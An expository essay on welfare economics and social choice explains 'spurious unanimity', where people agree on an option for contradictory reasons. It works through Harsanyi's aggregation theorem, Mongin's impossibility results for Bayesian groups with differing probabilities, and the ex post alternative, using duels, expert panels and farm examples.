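# The Pareto Principle and Spurious Unanimity When People Hold Different Probabilities

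## Beliefs, utilities and the Pareto principle

Under the Pareto principle, if every member of a group prefers one option to another, the group should prefer it too. The principle is named after the Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto. Welfare economics relies heavily on it, as does social choice theory, the study of how groups can combine their members' judgements. Difficulties arise when the options are uncertain and people assign different probabilities to what will happen, because two people can then prefer the same option for contradictory reasons. Mongin (2015) called this *spurious unanimity* in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, a paper he wrote in 1997.

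### The duel

*Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, 2004) illustrates the problem with two gentlemen who agree to fight a duel at dawn. Either man can still back down. If they fight, one wins and the other dies. Across the outcomes "1 wins, no duel, 2 wins", the first man's utilities are (1, 0, −5) and the second man's are (−5, 0, 1). Compared with not fighting, each man would lose five times as much by dying as he would gain by winning.

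A man who gives himself a probability p of winning expects p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−5) = 6p − 5 from the duel. Staying at home gives him 0, so he accepts only if p is greater than 5/6, or about 83 percent (Gilboa and his co-authors round this to "at least 85 percent"). Suppose each man puts his own chances at 90 percent. The duel is then worth 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 to each, and both prefer to fight. Yet exactly one of them will die, so their total utility after the duel is 1 − 5 = −4 whoever wins.

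The two men cannot both be well calibrated. If the first man's true chance of winning is q, he should want the duel only when q is above 5/6, and his opponent should want it only when q is below 1/6. No value of q satisfies both conditions. At an even chance, each man's expected utility is −2.

Under the Pareto principle, however, the *social observer*, meaning whoever ranks options on behalf of the group, such as a planner or a government, must rank the duel above no duel. Gilboa and colleagues find this hard to accept, since the two men agree only because their disagreement about tastes and their disagreement about beliefs happen to cancel. They argue only that society should not cite the men's unanimity to justify the duel, not that anyone should stop it. The problem comes from how reasons differ across the group, not from muddled thinking by either man. Mongin explicitly has in mind ideally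 reflective people who could each state and defend their reasons.

### Acts, states and subjective expected utility

Breaking down the two men's preferences helps show what they agree and disagree about. The usual tool is the framework that the statistician Leonard Savage set out in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). A *state* is a full description of whatever the person is uncertain about. A *consequence* is what the person ends up with. An *act* is an option, which Savage described by the consequence it has in each state. We can describe the duel with only two states and two acts. The brackets give the first man's utility, then the second man's.

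| | The first man would win | The second man would win |
|---|---|---|
| Fight | second man dies (1, −5) | first man dies (−5, 1) |
| Do not fight | both live (0, 0) | both live (0, 0) |
| *First man's probability* | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| *Second man's probability* | 0.1 | 0.9 |

A person who follows *subjective expected utility* multiplies the utility of an act's consequence in each state by his own probability for that state, adds up the results, and prefers the act with the higher total. Person i gives act a the value Σ Pᵢ(s) × Uᵢ(a(s)), where the sum runs over all states s, Pᵢ is his probability function and Uᵢ is his utility function.

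Savage derived probabilities and utilities from a person's preferences between acts. He imposed axioms on these preferences, such as transitivity (someone who prefers a to b and b to c also prefers a to c), and proved that anyone who satisfies the axioms ranks acts as if by expected utility, with their own probability and utility functions. The probability function is unique, and the utility function is unique except for the choice of zero and unit, just as Celsius and Fahrenheit measure the same temperatures with different zeros and units.

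Because of this uniqueness, we can describe a person's reasons precisely. A preference for one act over another depends on beliefs (the probabilities) and tastes (the utilities), and as Mongin notes, the theory allows no other kind of reason. Separating the two requires assuming that a consequence has the same utility in every state in which it occurs, and this assumption is not always harmless. In the duel, the two men rank the two deaths in opposite orders and hold opposite views about which death is likely, yet the products of probability and utility still come to 0.4 for each man.

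### Versions of the principle

Economists use the name "Pareto principle" for several rules of different strength.

- **Weak Pareto:** if everyone strictly prefers a to b, the observer must strictly prefer a to b.
- **Pareto indifference:** if everyone is indifferent between a and b, the observer must be indifferent too.
- **Strict Pareto:** if everyone finds a at least as good as b, and at least one person strictly prefers a, the observer must strictly prefer a.
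- **Strong Pareto:** Pareto indifference and strict Pareto together.

The duellists' confidence determines which Pareto conditions apply. When both men put their chances of winning at 90 percent, weak Pareto alone requires the observer to prefer the duel. If the second man gives himself exactly 5/6, he is indifferent, so weak Pareto no longer applies, but strict Pareto still requires the observer to prefer the duel. If both men give themselves exactly 5/6, Pareto indifference requires the observer to be indifferent between peace and a duel that is certain to kill someone.

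Mongin and Pivato (2018) point out that under uncertainty one can consult people's preferences either before or after the uncertainty resolves. The *ex ante Pareto principle* applies to preferences between acts. If everyone prefers one act to another, given their own probabilities and utilities, the observer must prefer it too. The *ex post Pareto principle* applies only to preferences between final consequences, so the observer needs a further rule to rank uncertain acts, such as expected utility calculated with the observer's own probabilities.

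The two principles give different results for the duel. Ex ante, both men want to fight, so the observer must favour fighting. Ex post, whichever man would die prefers peace, so they are not unanimous and the observer is free to rank the duel last. Mongin observes that defenders of the ex post principle mean it for decisions that people take before they know the state, so the principles do not differ in timing, despite their labels. In his reading, these defenders object to the ex ante principle only when people's probabilities differ.

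### Harsanyi's theorem

The ex ante principle owes much of its standing in ethics to a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955, in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*. Suppose that each individual ranks prospects by expected utility, that the observer does so too, that they all use the same probabilities, and that Pareto indifference holds. Then the observer's utility function is a weighted sum of the individuals' utility functions:

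U₀ = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + wₙUₙ

In Harsanyi's theorem, social utility is a weighted sum of individual utilities (up to a constant that doesn't affect the ranking). This is surprising because none of the premises involves adding across people. *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) shows where the sum comes from with an example about fruit.

Ann and Bob each receive one piece of fruit. Both like bananas most and coconuts least, so a banana counts as 1 and a coconut as 0 on each person's scale. Ann's utility for an apple is the number a at which she is indifferent between a sure apple and a gamble that gives a banana with probability a and a coconut otherwise. We define Bob's utility for a strawberry, s, in the same way. The observer's scale runs from 0 (both get coconuts) to 1 (both get bananas). We want the observer's utility x for the outcome in which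 Ann gets an apple and Bob gets a strawberry.

Suppose there are two gambles on a fair coin. In the joint gamble, heads gives Ann the apple and Bob the strawberry, and tails gives each of them a coconut. In the split gamble, heads gives Ann the apple and Bob a coconut, and tails gives Ann a coconut and Bob the strawberry. In either gamble, Ann has an even chance of the apple or a coconut, and Bob has an even chance of the strawberry or a coconut. Both are therefore indifferent between the gambles, so by Pareto indifference the observer is too.

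The observer's expected utility for the joint gamble is x/2, since the outcome where both get coconuts has utility 0. For the split gamble, it is half the utility of "apple for Ann, coconut for Bob" plus half the utility of "coconut for Ann, strawberry for Bob". The two gambles are equally good, so x equals the sum of those two utilities.

We can now connect each of them to one person's tastes. When Bob gets a coconut either way, the choice affects only Ann, who is indifferent between her apple and a chance a of a banana. By Pareto indifference, the observer is indifferent too. If the observer's utility for "banana for Ann, coconut for Bob" is w, then "apple for Ann, coconut for Bob" is worth a × w. By the same reasoning, "coconut for Ann, strawberry for Bob" is worth s × v, where v is the observer's utility for "coconut for Ann, banana for Bob". Hence x = wa + vs, a weighted sum of Ann's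 and Bob's utilities. If the weights w and v are one half each, and the utilities a and s are 0.6 and 0.8, the observer's utility x is 0.7.

The derivation works only because everyone agrees that the coin is fair. If the gambles depend on rain tomorrow instead of heads, and Bob thinks rain is 80 percent likely, he sees a 0.8 chance of a strawberry in the joint gamble and a 0.2 chance in the split one. He therefore strictly prefers the joint gamble, and Pareto indifference no longer applies. The last step also depends on shared probabilities. If Ann thinks her gamble gives her a banana with probability a, but the observer assigns a different probability, then the number in the observer's sum is no longer Ann's utility.

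Baccelli and Pivato (2020) explain in *Philippe Mongin (1950-2020)* that Harsanyi did not face this difficulty because he worked with lotteries whose probabilities are objective. Gilboa and colleagues consider that a serious restriction, since much real disagreement is about how to reach shared goals.

The theorem also has two smaller limitations. Harsanyi's 1955 version assumes only Pareto indifference, so the weights can be zero or negative; strong Pareto makes them positive. The proof also assumes that any outcome for one person can be combined with any outcome for anyone else, which Harsanyi made explicit only in 1992. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk think this assumption is harmless because ethical theory can consider merely possible cases and because other proofs do without it.

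Amartya Sen raised the more substantial objection that utilities in Harsanyi's sense describe a person's attitude to risk and need not measure well-being. For example, if utility is the square root of well-being, the total utility of two people is about 4.5 when each has 5 units of well-being, but about 3.2 when one has 10 and the other has 0, although total well-being is the same. So a weighted sum of utilities is not necessarily utilitarian. For the same reason, the figure of −4 in the duel is meaningful only if one puts the two men's utilities on a common scale.

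The conflict in the duel example does not depend much on the choice of scale, though. If the observer gives the men positive weights w₁ and w₂, the duel's utility is w₁ − 5w₂ when the first man wins and w₂ − 5w₁ when the second does. Both numbers are negative unless one man counts at least five times as much as the other. An observer who weighs the two men anywhere near equally will therefore rank the duel below peace, whatever the observer's own probabilities, but the ex ante principle requires ranking it above peace. The conflict is general. Mongin proved in 1995 that, dictatorship aside, the ex ante principle is essentially incompatible with differing beliefs.

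### Why rational people might hold different priors

One way out is to deny that rational people can disagree in this way. A person's *prior* is the set of probabilities he or she holds before making the relevant observations. Two people with the same prior can still end up with different probabilities because they have seen different things. Harsanyi argued in 1968 that all rational disagreement arises this way, because people who have always received exactly the same information have no rational basis for holding different probabilities. Economists call this the common prior assumption, or the Harsanyi doctrine.

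Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, showed how strong the doctrine is. Something is *common knowledge* between two people if both know it, each knows that the other knows it, and so on. Aumann proved that if two people have the same prior, and their current probabilities for an event are common knowledge, then those probabilities are equal, even if they have quite different information. Suppose both start by regarding every possible bias of a coin as equally likely. One then sees a single toss land heads and the other sees a different toss land tails, so they put the chance of heads on the next toss at 2/3 and 1/3. Once they tell each other these numbers, each can work out what the other saw, and both move to 1/2. When the numbers reveal less about what each person saw, they may need to exchange them several times, but they will not stop while their numbers differ.

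The duellists can hardly meet these conditions. If each says he is 90 percent sure of winning, and they believe each other to be sincere, it becomes common knowledge that one gives the first man a 0.9 chance of winning and the other gives him 0.1. Two men with the same prior could not continue to disagree once this was common knowledge.

People remain in such positions all the time, and some economists have taken this as evidence against common priors. Morris (1995), in *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory*, asks why economists accept that utilities are personal but resist truly personal probabilities, when Savage's theory derives both for each individual. The comparison has force because Savage's axioms concern how one person's preferences fit together, so two people can satisfy all of them with different priors.

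However, everyday disagreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Aumann called it inconclusive, since people may suspect each other of systematic errors in reasoning even when they respect each other's judgement. Lederman, in *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree* (2014), adds that Aumann's proof relies on more than a shared prior. For instance, it must be common knowledge which prior the two people share and that both update on evidence in the standard Bayesian way. Lederman constructs cases in which people share a prior but one of these conditions fails, and they go on disagreeing openly. Scientists who have argued for decades might be in that situation.

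Whether rational people with the same information should have the same beliefs remains disputed. Hanson (2006) describes Aumann as holding that they should, and Morris as among those whom the argument does not persuade. Hanson narrows the dispute somewhat by showing that Bayesians who agree closely enough about where their priors came from must have the same priors, so people whose priors differ must also disagree about their origins. Even a firm believer in common priors has to allow for differing probabilities in practice, since people often have to choose before they have pooled what they know.

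## The impossibility theorems and their first examples

The obvious way to choose on behalf of people whose probabilities still differ is to average their probabilities, average their utilities, and pick the option with the highest expected utility. In *Decision Analysis* (1968), the decision theorist Howard Raiffa described a case where this fails because the experts all prefer one option but their averaged probabilities and utilities favour another.

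### Raiffa's experts

Suppose two experts advise on a project that leads to consequence c if an event E happens and to c′ if it doesn't. Expert 1 thinks E is likely and hopes for c, while Expert 2 thinks E is unlikely and hopes for c′.

| | Probability of E | Utility of c | Utility of c′ | Value of the project | Value of the status quo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 0.8 | 10 | −10 | 6 | 1 |
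| Expert 2 | 0.2 | −10 | 10 | 6 | 1 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Expert 1 values the project at 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−10) = 6, and expert 2 gets 6 from the mirror-image calculation, so both prefer it to the status quo. An observer who uses the averages in the last row values the project at 0 and keeps the status quo.

Each expert assigns a high probability to the consequence he likes, and this pairing of belief and taste makes the project attractive to him. The pairing disappears when the observer averages the experts' probabilities and utilities separately.

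Unequal weights help only if they are very unequal. If expert 1 has weight w in both averages and expert 2 has 1 − w, the observer values the project at 6(2w − 1)². This is more than 1 only if one of the experts has over 70 percent of the weight. If the status quo were worth 5 to each expert, they would still both prefer the project, but the observer would agree only if one of them had about 96 percent of the weight. As the value of the status quo approaches 6, the observer has to leave the decision almost entirely to one expert.

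To explain why an observer might care about the experts' preferences, rather than their opinions about E, Mongin's *The Paradox of the Bayesian Experts* describes an insurer who consults a panel about which version of a new policy to sell. If the insurer doesn't know how to elicit probabilities from people, he can only ask the experts which versions they prefer and build his own ranking from their answers. It would then be odd for him to ignore a unanimous answer, or for his own ranking to be less coherent than theirs.

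### What the theorems prove

Some other rule might work better than averaging. In *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs and Values*, Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979) considered every procedure in which the group's beliefs depend only on the members' beliefs, its values depend only on the members' values, and the group then maximises expected utility. They also required that the group adopt any belief its members share, and that its decisions always be Pareto optimal, so that no other option is better for some members and worse for none. They proved that only procedures that are dictatorial for beliefs meet these conditions, which means the group has to copy one member's probabilities.

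Keeping beliefs and values separate is a demanding requirement. If two people assign probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 to an event E, the group must settle on its own probability for E without considering their tastes. It must then use that probability whether their tastes coincide, clash or concern different things.

Teddy Seidenfeld, Joseph Kadane and Mark Schervish showed in *On the Shared Preferences of Two Bayesian Decision Makers* (1989) that, for two people, an observer cannot do better by considering beliefs and tastes together. Mongin, who proved a closely related result, gives the precise conditions. If two people's probabilities differ, and their utility functions are neither equivalent nor exact opposites, an observer who maximises expected utility can satisfy weak Pareto only by having the same probabilities and utilities as one of them. Under these conditions, no such observer can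 satisfy strict Pareto.

Mongin (1995), in *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation*, extended the result to larger groups in Savage's framework. He took people's preferences as given and asked only whether a suitable ranking exists for the observer, so the theorem doesn't depend on how the observer would rank options if those preferences were different. In 1998, he proved a parallel theorem in the framework of Francis Anscombe and Robert Aumann, which has finitely many states and lets consequences be lotteries with known odds.

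For more than two people, Mongin's conditions concern *independence*, which is stronger than everyone being different. Probabilities are independent if nobody's probability function is a weighted sum of other people's (the weights may be negative). Utilities are independent if nobody's utility function is such a sum of other people's plus a constant. Mongin notes that this is equivalent to there being, for each person, two lotteries between which only that person is not indifferent. His results for the 1998 framework are as follows.

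| | Independent utilities | Independent probabilities | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Pareto indifference** | The observer has someone's probabilities | The observer has someone's utilities, or their exact opposite | The observer has one person's probabilities, and that person's utilities or their opposite |
| **Weak Pareto** | The observer has someone's probabilities | The observer has someone's utilities | The observer has one person's probabilities and utilities |
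| **Strict or strong Pareto** | Everyone must have the same probabilities | Everyone's utilities must be equivalent or opposite | Contradiction |

Mongin uses "dictator" for a person whose probabilities or utilities the observer shares. The word overstates the result, since such a person need not have any power over the observer. Hylland and Zeckhauser's dictatorship is closer to the ordinary meaning, because it describes a procedure that would still follow the same person if people's beliefs changed.

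### A proof for finitely many states

The first step uses Harsanyi's theorem. In the Anscombe–Aumann framework, one can mix two acts by tossing a coin between their consequences in each state. This makes acts behave like Harsanyi's lotteries, so Pareto indifference implies that the observer's expected utility is a weighted sum of the individuals' expected utilities, plus a constant.

Now choose any consequence r and set everyone's utility for it to zero, including the observer's. Consider an act that gives c in state s and r in every other state. Its expected utility for person i is just Pᵢ(s)Uᵢ(c), since all the other terms are zero. For every state s and consequence c we therefore have:

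P₀(s)U₀(c) = w₁P₁(s)U₁(c) + w₂P₂(s)U₂(c) + … + wₙPₙ(s)Uₙ(c)

We can write each side as a table with a row for each state and a column for each consequence. On the left, every row is a multiple of the same list of numbers, the observer's utilities, so the table has *rank one*. Each term on the right is also a table of rank one, but a sum of such tables usually has a higher rank. When the probabilities and the utilities are both linearly independent, the rank of the sum equals the number of people with nonzero weights.

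So at most one weight can be nonzero, and at least one must be, because otherwise the observer would be indifferent between everything. If the nonzero weight belongs to person i, then P₀(s)U₀(c) = wᵢPᵢ(s)Uᵢ(c), so the observer has person i's probabilities and a multiple of person i's utilities. Weak Pareto makes this multiple positive. Strong Pareto requires every weight to be positive, which is impossible with two or more people.

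We can check this with Raiffa's experts. Let r be the status quo, and subtract 1 from all utilities so that r is worth 0. Expert 1's utilities for c and c′ become 9 and −11, and expert 2's become −11 and 9. With weights of 1 each, the right-hand side is:

| | c | c′ |
|---|---|---|
| E happens | 0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × (−11) = 5 | 0.8 × (−11) + 0.2 × 9 = −7 |
| E does not happen | 0.2 × 9 + 0.8 × (−11) = −7 | 0.2 × (−11) + 0.8 × 9 = 5 |

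Neither row is a multiple of the other, so no single pair of probability and utility functions could produce this table. The same is true for any other weights unless one expert's weight is zero, because a two-by-two table has rank one only if its diagonal products are equal, and here they differ by 24w₁w₂.

Mongin finishes the proof in another way, which shows how much follows from independent utilities alone. Adding the equation up over all states gives U₀(c) = Σ wᵢUᵢ(c), because each person's probabilities sum to one. Substituting this for U₀(c) in the original equation gives:

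Σ wᵢ[P₀(s) − Pᵢ(s)]Uᵢ(c) = 0

If the utilities are independent, every coefficient in this sum must be zero. Anyone with a nonzero weight must therefore have the same probabilities as the observer, so two people who assign different probabilities to even one event cannot both have nonzero weights.

The conflict also arises without opposed interests. Suppose only Ann cares whether she gets soup or salad for lunch, and only Bob cares whether he gets cake or fruit. Ann thinks rain is 80 percent likely, and Bob thinks it is 20 percent likely. Bob is indifferent between weather gambles that affect only Ann's lunch, so under strict Pareto the observer must rank them as Ann does, which requires putting rain at 80 percent. By the same reasoning, the observer must put rain at 20 percent to rank Bob's gambles as he does, and no single probability meets both requirements.

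In his paper on spurious unanimity, Mongin says that, roughly speaking, the theorem's technical conditions ensure that the Pareto principle applies to at least one genuine and one spurious case of unanimity. The lunch gambles fit this description only loosely because, although Ann and Bob disagree about the rain, Bob's indifference does not depend on his opinion about it.

### Groups that escape the theorem

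An observer can sometimes satisfy strong Pareto for groups that do not meet Mongin's conditions. If everyone has the same utilities, the observer can adopt those utilities and average the probabilities. If everyone has the same probabilities, the observer can adopt those probabilities and use Harsanyi's weighted sum of utilities.

Mixed cases appear with three people. Suppose Ann and Bob have the same tastes but put the probability of rain at 0.8 and 0.2, while Cara has different tastes and puts it at 0.5. An observer who also puts it at 0.5 and adds up all three utility functions satisfies strong Pareto. Ann's and Bob's expected utilities add up to twice the expected utility of their common utility function at a probability of 0.5. Since Cara's probability is also 0.5, the observer's expected utility equals the sum of all three people's expected utilities.

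Oddly, though, this solution makes the weight given to Bob's interests depend on Cara's beliefs about the weather. If Cara puts the probability of rain at 0.7, the observer must do so too, and the weighted average of Ann's and Bob's probabilities must equal 0.7. The observer must then give Ann five times as much weight as Bob.

How often such exceptions arise depends on the problem. Probabilities can be independent only if there are at least as many states as people, so a large panel facing a yes-or-no question never has independent probabilities. Even then, independent utilities alone force the observer to copy someone's probabilities, and utilities are independent whenever each member cares about something that nobody else cares about.

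### Letting the observer's utilities depend on the state

The table for Raiffa's experts also suggests a way to avoid the impossibility result. It puts c 5 units above the status quo if E happens and 7 units below it otherwise. An observer with one utility number for c cannot reproduce this, but an observer with *state-dependent utility* can, because they may value the same consequence differently in different states.

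Individuals sometimes need this freedom as well. Mongin's example is a person whose preferences may depend on whether they survive. If we allow the observer the same freedom, the impossibility no longer holds, because the observer can add up everyone's expected utilities with positive weights. The resulting ranking is complete and transitive, and it satisfies every version of the Pareto principle, whatever the individuals' beliefs and tastes.

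However, the observer no longer has definite beliefs. In Mongin's words, "Bayesianism vanishes at the same time as the paradox". The table shows only products of probability and utility, and many pairs of numbers have the same product. If the observer puts E at 0.5, the utility of c is 10 when E happens and −14 when it doesn't. If the observer puts E at 0.9, the two utilities are about 5.6 and −70. Both descriptions give the same ranking of every act, so the observer's preferences give no reason to choose one probability over the other.

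The observer's utilities are also hard to justify, because they in effect give each person more weight in the states that this person considers likely. In the duel, an observer who adds up the two men's expected utilities and puts their chances at 50–50 gives the first man's interests a weight of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 in the state where he wins and 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 in the state where he dies. The second man's weights are the reverse. Whichever man wins, the duel is therefore worth 1.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−5) = 0.8 to the observer. The observer approves of the duel in both states because each man's interests count for little in the state where he dies.

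In 1983, Edi Karni, David Schmeidler and Karl Vind proposed a method intended to allow state-dependent utilities while keeping probabilities definite. A person says what she would prefer if her probabilities had certain given values. Her answers reveal her utilities in each state, and comparing these answers with her actual preferences reveals her actual probabilities. Mongin doubts that people can always make sense of preferences based on probabilities they don't hold, but he regards the method as a serious attempt.

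When Mongin applies the Pareto conditions to both the hypothetical and the actual preferences, the impossibility returns in only some states. His example has two holidaymakers. In good weather, one cares only about rock climbing versus canoeing, and the other only about a picnic versus a swim. In bad weather, neither cares which of the four they do. Their utilities are therefore independent only in good weather. An observer who distinguishes several kinds of good weather must copy one person's relative probabilities for them, but the theorem does not constrain the observer's relative probabilities for kinds of bad weather. Mongin concludes that state-dependent utility is not a reliable way to avoid the impossibility.

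Even with state-independence, however, the "unique" probability in theories like Savage's depends on which outcomes we treat as constant across states, as Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane point out in *State-dependent utilities*. Often several choices are reasonable, and they can yield different probabilities for the same preferences. Whether two people disagree about probabilities, as the impossibility theorems require, can therefore depend partly on how we describe the outcomes.

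### Weaker theories than expected utility

The problem might instead lie in expected utility theory. Under one of its central axioms, the *sure-thing principle*, states in which two acts have the same consequences should not affect which act a person prefers. Many theories of caution under uncertainty reject this axiom. Stéphane Zuber dropped it in *Harsanyi's Theorem without the Sure-Thing Principle* (2016) and kept a much weaker condition. Nakamura (2025), in *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?*, reports that Zuber still found it difficult to respect everyone's preferences.

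Nakamura goes further by allowing people and the observer to leave some acts unranked and even to have intransitive preferences. In his model, a person takes every probability function p seriously to some degree. A number c(p) measures how implausible she finds p, and it is zero for the probabilities she finds most plausible. She considers act f at least as good as act g if the following holds for every p:

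(expected utility of f under p) + c(p) ≥ (expected utility of g under p)

A probability she finds implausible can therefore block her from preferring f only if it favours g by a wide margin.

Nakamura assumes that for each person there are two outcomes that matter only to that person. He then shows that if the observer considers f at least as good as g whenever everyone else does, the observer's utility function is a weighted sum of the individuals' utility functions, with weights αᵢ that are zero or positive. The same condition also implies that, for every p and every person i, the observer's implausibility score must be at least αᵢcᵢ(p).

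The second condition is very restrictive. The observer must find some probability most plausible, with a score of zero. (Otherwise the observer could rate an act at least as good as one that is slightly better in every state.) Everyone with a positive weight must also give this probability a score of zero. If Ann finds a 50 percent chance of rain most plausible and Bob 51 percent, the observer has to give no weight to one of them, even if each finds the other's figure almost as plausible.

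In a simpler model, each person has a set of acceptable probabilities and treats them all alike. If Ann accepts anything from 40 to 60 percent and Bob anything from 41 to 61 percent, their sets overlap and the observer can give weight to both people. It is harder to respect everyone when the model also includes how plausible people find each probability.

Nakamura obtains the same restriction from a much weaker unanimity condition, under which the observer must follow one person's preference for an act only if everyone else finds that act at least as good in every state. Other people's beliefs are then irrelevant, as Bob's are when only Ann's lunch is at stake. The result is strong evidence that a looser theory of rationality would not solve the problem. Even when the observer's preferences need not be complete or transitive, an arbitrarily small difference in what people find most plausible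 still excludes someone.

### Giving up Pareto or the Bayesian observer

If people's beliefs and tastes are diverse enough, an observer can both respect their unanimous preferences and maximise expected utility only by copying one person's preferences. According to Mongin, most writers respond by giving up the ex ante Pareto principle. They usually argue that rationality requires maximising expected utility, and that an observer who judges what society should do must be rational.

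Mongin agrees with the conclusion but thinks this argument is incomplete. Even if individuals ought to maximise expected utility, it doesn't follow that whoever ranks options on their behalf should too. He finds the case stronger when the observer is a person, like the insurer, rather than a collective. The insurer is making his own decision, so it seems natural to hold him to the same standards as the experts he consults. Mongin therefore states a "highly qualified" preference for giving up the Pareto principle.

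Billot and Vergopoulos (2014) give a contrasting example in *Utilitarianism with Prior Heterogeneity*. A father can pay for a three-year degree for each of his children, Alice and Bob, or for eight years of study up to a PhD for whichever of them does better in the next school test. The shorter degree is worth 3 to each child. The PhD is worth 8 to the child who gets it, and the other child gets 0. Each child thinks the other has a two-thirds chance of doing better, so each values the PhD plan at 8/3, or about 2.7, and prefers the two shorter degrees. If the father weighs the children equally and maximises expected utility, he values the shorter degrees at 3 and the PhD plan at 4, whatever he thinks of their chances, so he chooses the PhD plan against both children's preferences.

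Billot and Vergopoulos find this as counterintuitive as approving the duel. The two cases are similar, since in each the two people can't both be right about their chances. But the example doesn't isolate the Pareto principle, because the shorter degrees also treat the children equally. A father who dislikes leaving one child with nothing has a reason to choose the shorter degrees even if he ignores what the children expect from the test.

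Their own solution changes what the observer's probabilities are about. The father assigns probabilities to combinations of opinions, such as "Alice thinks Bob will do better, and Bob thinks Alice will". He obtains them by multiplying the children's probabilities, as if their opinions were independent. He then values the PhD plan at 8/3, so he agrees with the children. In general, this method gives the same ranking as a weighted sum of everyone's expected utilities. The father's probabilities satisfy the formal rules, but he can't use them to judge what is likely to happen, because they give a 1/9 chance to a case in which both children receive the PhD, although he can afford only one.

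Anyone who keeps the full Pareto principle faces this difficulty. The observer can always follow unanimous preferences by adding up people's expected utilities, but then has no probabilities to serve as an estimate of the facts. That may be acceptable for an observer who only arbitrates between people's preferences, but it is a more serious loss for an insurer or a government, which also has to judge what will happen.

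Avoiding the impossibility does not require giving up the Pareto principle entirely. Gilboa and colleagues, for instance, apply it only to acts whose outcome probabilities everyone agrees on. But restricting the principle or setting it aside requires more information than applying it in full. Mongin's insurer could follow the experts' unanimous preferences without knowing why they held them. To form his own probabilities and utilities from theirs, he would have to find out what each expert believes and wants.

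## Judging outcomes instead of prospects

The *ex post school* in welfare economics keeps only the ex post Pareto principle, so the social observer may reject an uncertain prospect that everyone prefers. The school grew out of research on markets in the 1970s, about twenty years before Mongin proved his impossibility theorem for larger groups.

### Expectations and results

Starr (1973), in *Optimal Production and Allocation Under Uncertainty*, studied an economy in which people trade promises that depend on the state, such as grain to be delivered if there is a drought. Competitive trade in such an economy can reach a point where nobody's expected utility can rise without someone else's falling. Starr called reaching that point a "normative dead end", since what matters is how people actually fare. He proposed asking whether, in the state that occurs, a different distribution of goods before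 and after the event would have left someone better off and nobody worse off.

If utility functions are smooth, markets generally pass this test only when everyone gave the same probability to the state that occurred. Suppose Ann thought a drought was 80 percent likely and Bob thought it was 20 percent likely. They trade until both would give up the same amount of grain today for one more promise of grain in a drought. Bob accepts this rate although he thinks a drought is only a quarter as likely as Ann does. If the drought comes, extra grain is therefore worth four times as much to Bob as to Ann, relative to the grain each ate earlier. In hindsight, both would have gained if Bob had bought more promises from her. Starr adds that no other distribution would have been better for everyone in every state, because everyone would have preferred such a distribution from the start.

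Peter Hammond extended some of Starr's results to many periods in *Ex-ante and ex-post welfare optimality under uncertainty* (1981). He defended the ex post approach on ethical grounds in a chapter of *Utilitarianism and beyond* (Sen and Williams, 1982). In one example, Mr A thinks a horse is more likely to win than Mrs B does. A small bet at odds between their two estimates raises both people's expected utility, so under the ex ante principle an observer must prefer the bet to leaving their incomes equal. But one who values equality will think the bet makes things worse whichever horse wins. Such bets are available whenever probabilities differ, so an equal distribution of income can never be ex ante efficient among people who disagree.

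Hammond's other argument is that people's expected utilities can rest on false beliefs. Someone may think a state is possible when everyone else knows it is not. An observer who adds up expected utilities counts the benefits this person expects in that state, and may choose a policy that improves the person's "fool's paradise" over one that improves the person's actual life. Hammond thinks observers should instead use the best information they have.

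Defenders of the ex ante principle can reply that people have a right to take risks. Hammond considers a version of this reply that he finds in Milton Friedman, who defended inequalities that result from voluntary risk-taking. Hammond argues that if a successful investor has an unlimited right to his winnings, a failed one should have an unlimited duty to pay his debts, even by selling himself into slavery. Bankruptcy law limits that duty, so the right to take risks is not absolute. But this argument gives little reason to interfere with two adults who can both afford to lose a small bet.

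### The ex post procedure

Suppose Ann and Bob farm neighbouring land and are thinking of digging a channel between their fields. In a dry summer, it would draw water from Bob's fields to Ann's. In a wet summer, it would flood Ann's fields and drain Bob's. Without the channel, each has a utility of 0.

| | Dry summer | Wet summer |
|---|---|---|
| Ann's utility with the channel | 8 | −10 |
| Bob's utility with the channel | −5 | 6 |
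| **Social utility (sum)** | **3** | **−4** |
| Ann's probability | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Bob's probability | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| **Social probability (average)** | **0.55** | **0.45** |

Both want the channel. Ann expects 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × (−10) = 6.2 from it, and Bob expects 0.2 × (−5) + 0.8 × 6 = 3.8.

An ex post observer first combines the individuals' utilities for each consequence into a social utility, here by adding them. The observer then chooses a probability for each state, here by averaging Ann's and Bob's, and ranks the options by expected social utility. The channel is worth 0.55 × 3 + 0.45 × (−4) = −0.15, so the observer rejects it even though both farmers want it.

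The ex post Pareto principle does little to determine these numbers. Under mild conditions, it implies that social utility rises when one person's utility rises and nobody else's falls, but adding the utilities is a further, utilitarian step. An observer who adds them must still decide whether the utilities should reflect people's own attitudes to risk. In *Interview of Peter J. Hammond* (Mongin, 2019), Hammond says the observer could use these attitudes if they are ethically appropriate.

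The observer could also avoid overruling Ann and Bob by giving each of them more weight in the state they consider likely. As in the duel, this amounts to adding up their expected utilities. Hammond calls such weights "completely indefensible".

### Where the observer's probability comes from

Whether the channel is worth digging depends on the social probability q that the observer assigns to a dry summer. Its expected value is 3q − 4(1 − q) = 7q − 4, which is positive only if q is above 4/7, or about 57 percent. Ann's and Bob's estimates fall on opposite sides of this figure.

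In his 1982 chapter, Hammond bases the probability on what the planner knows. Mongin complains that the ex post school says little more than this. Its members tell the observer to consider all relevant information, which may or may not include the individuals' own opinions. Mongin also rejects the claim that an ex post observer needs less information about people. Someone's willingness to take a gamble may reveal what they know about the states, and an observer who wants good probabilities can't ignore that evidence.

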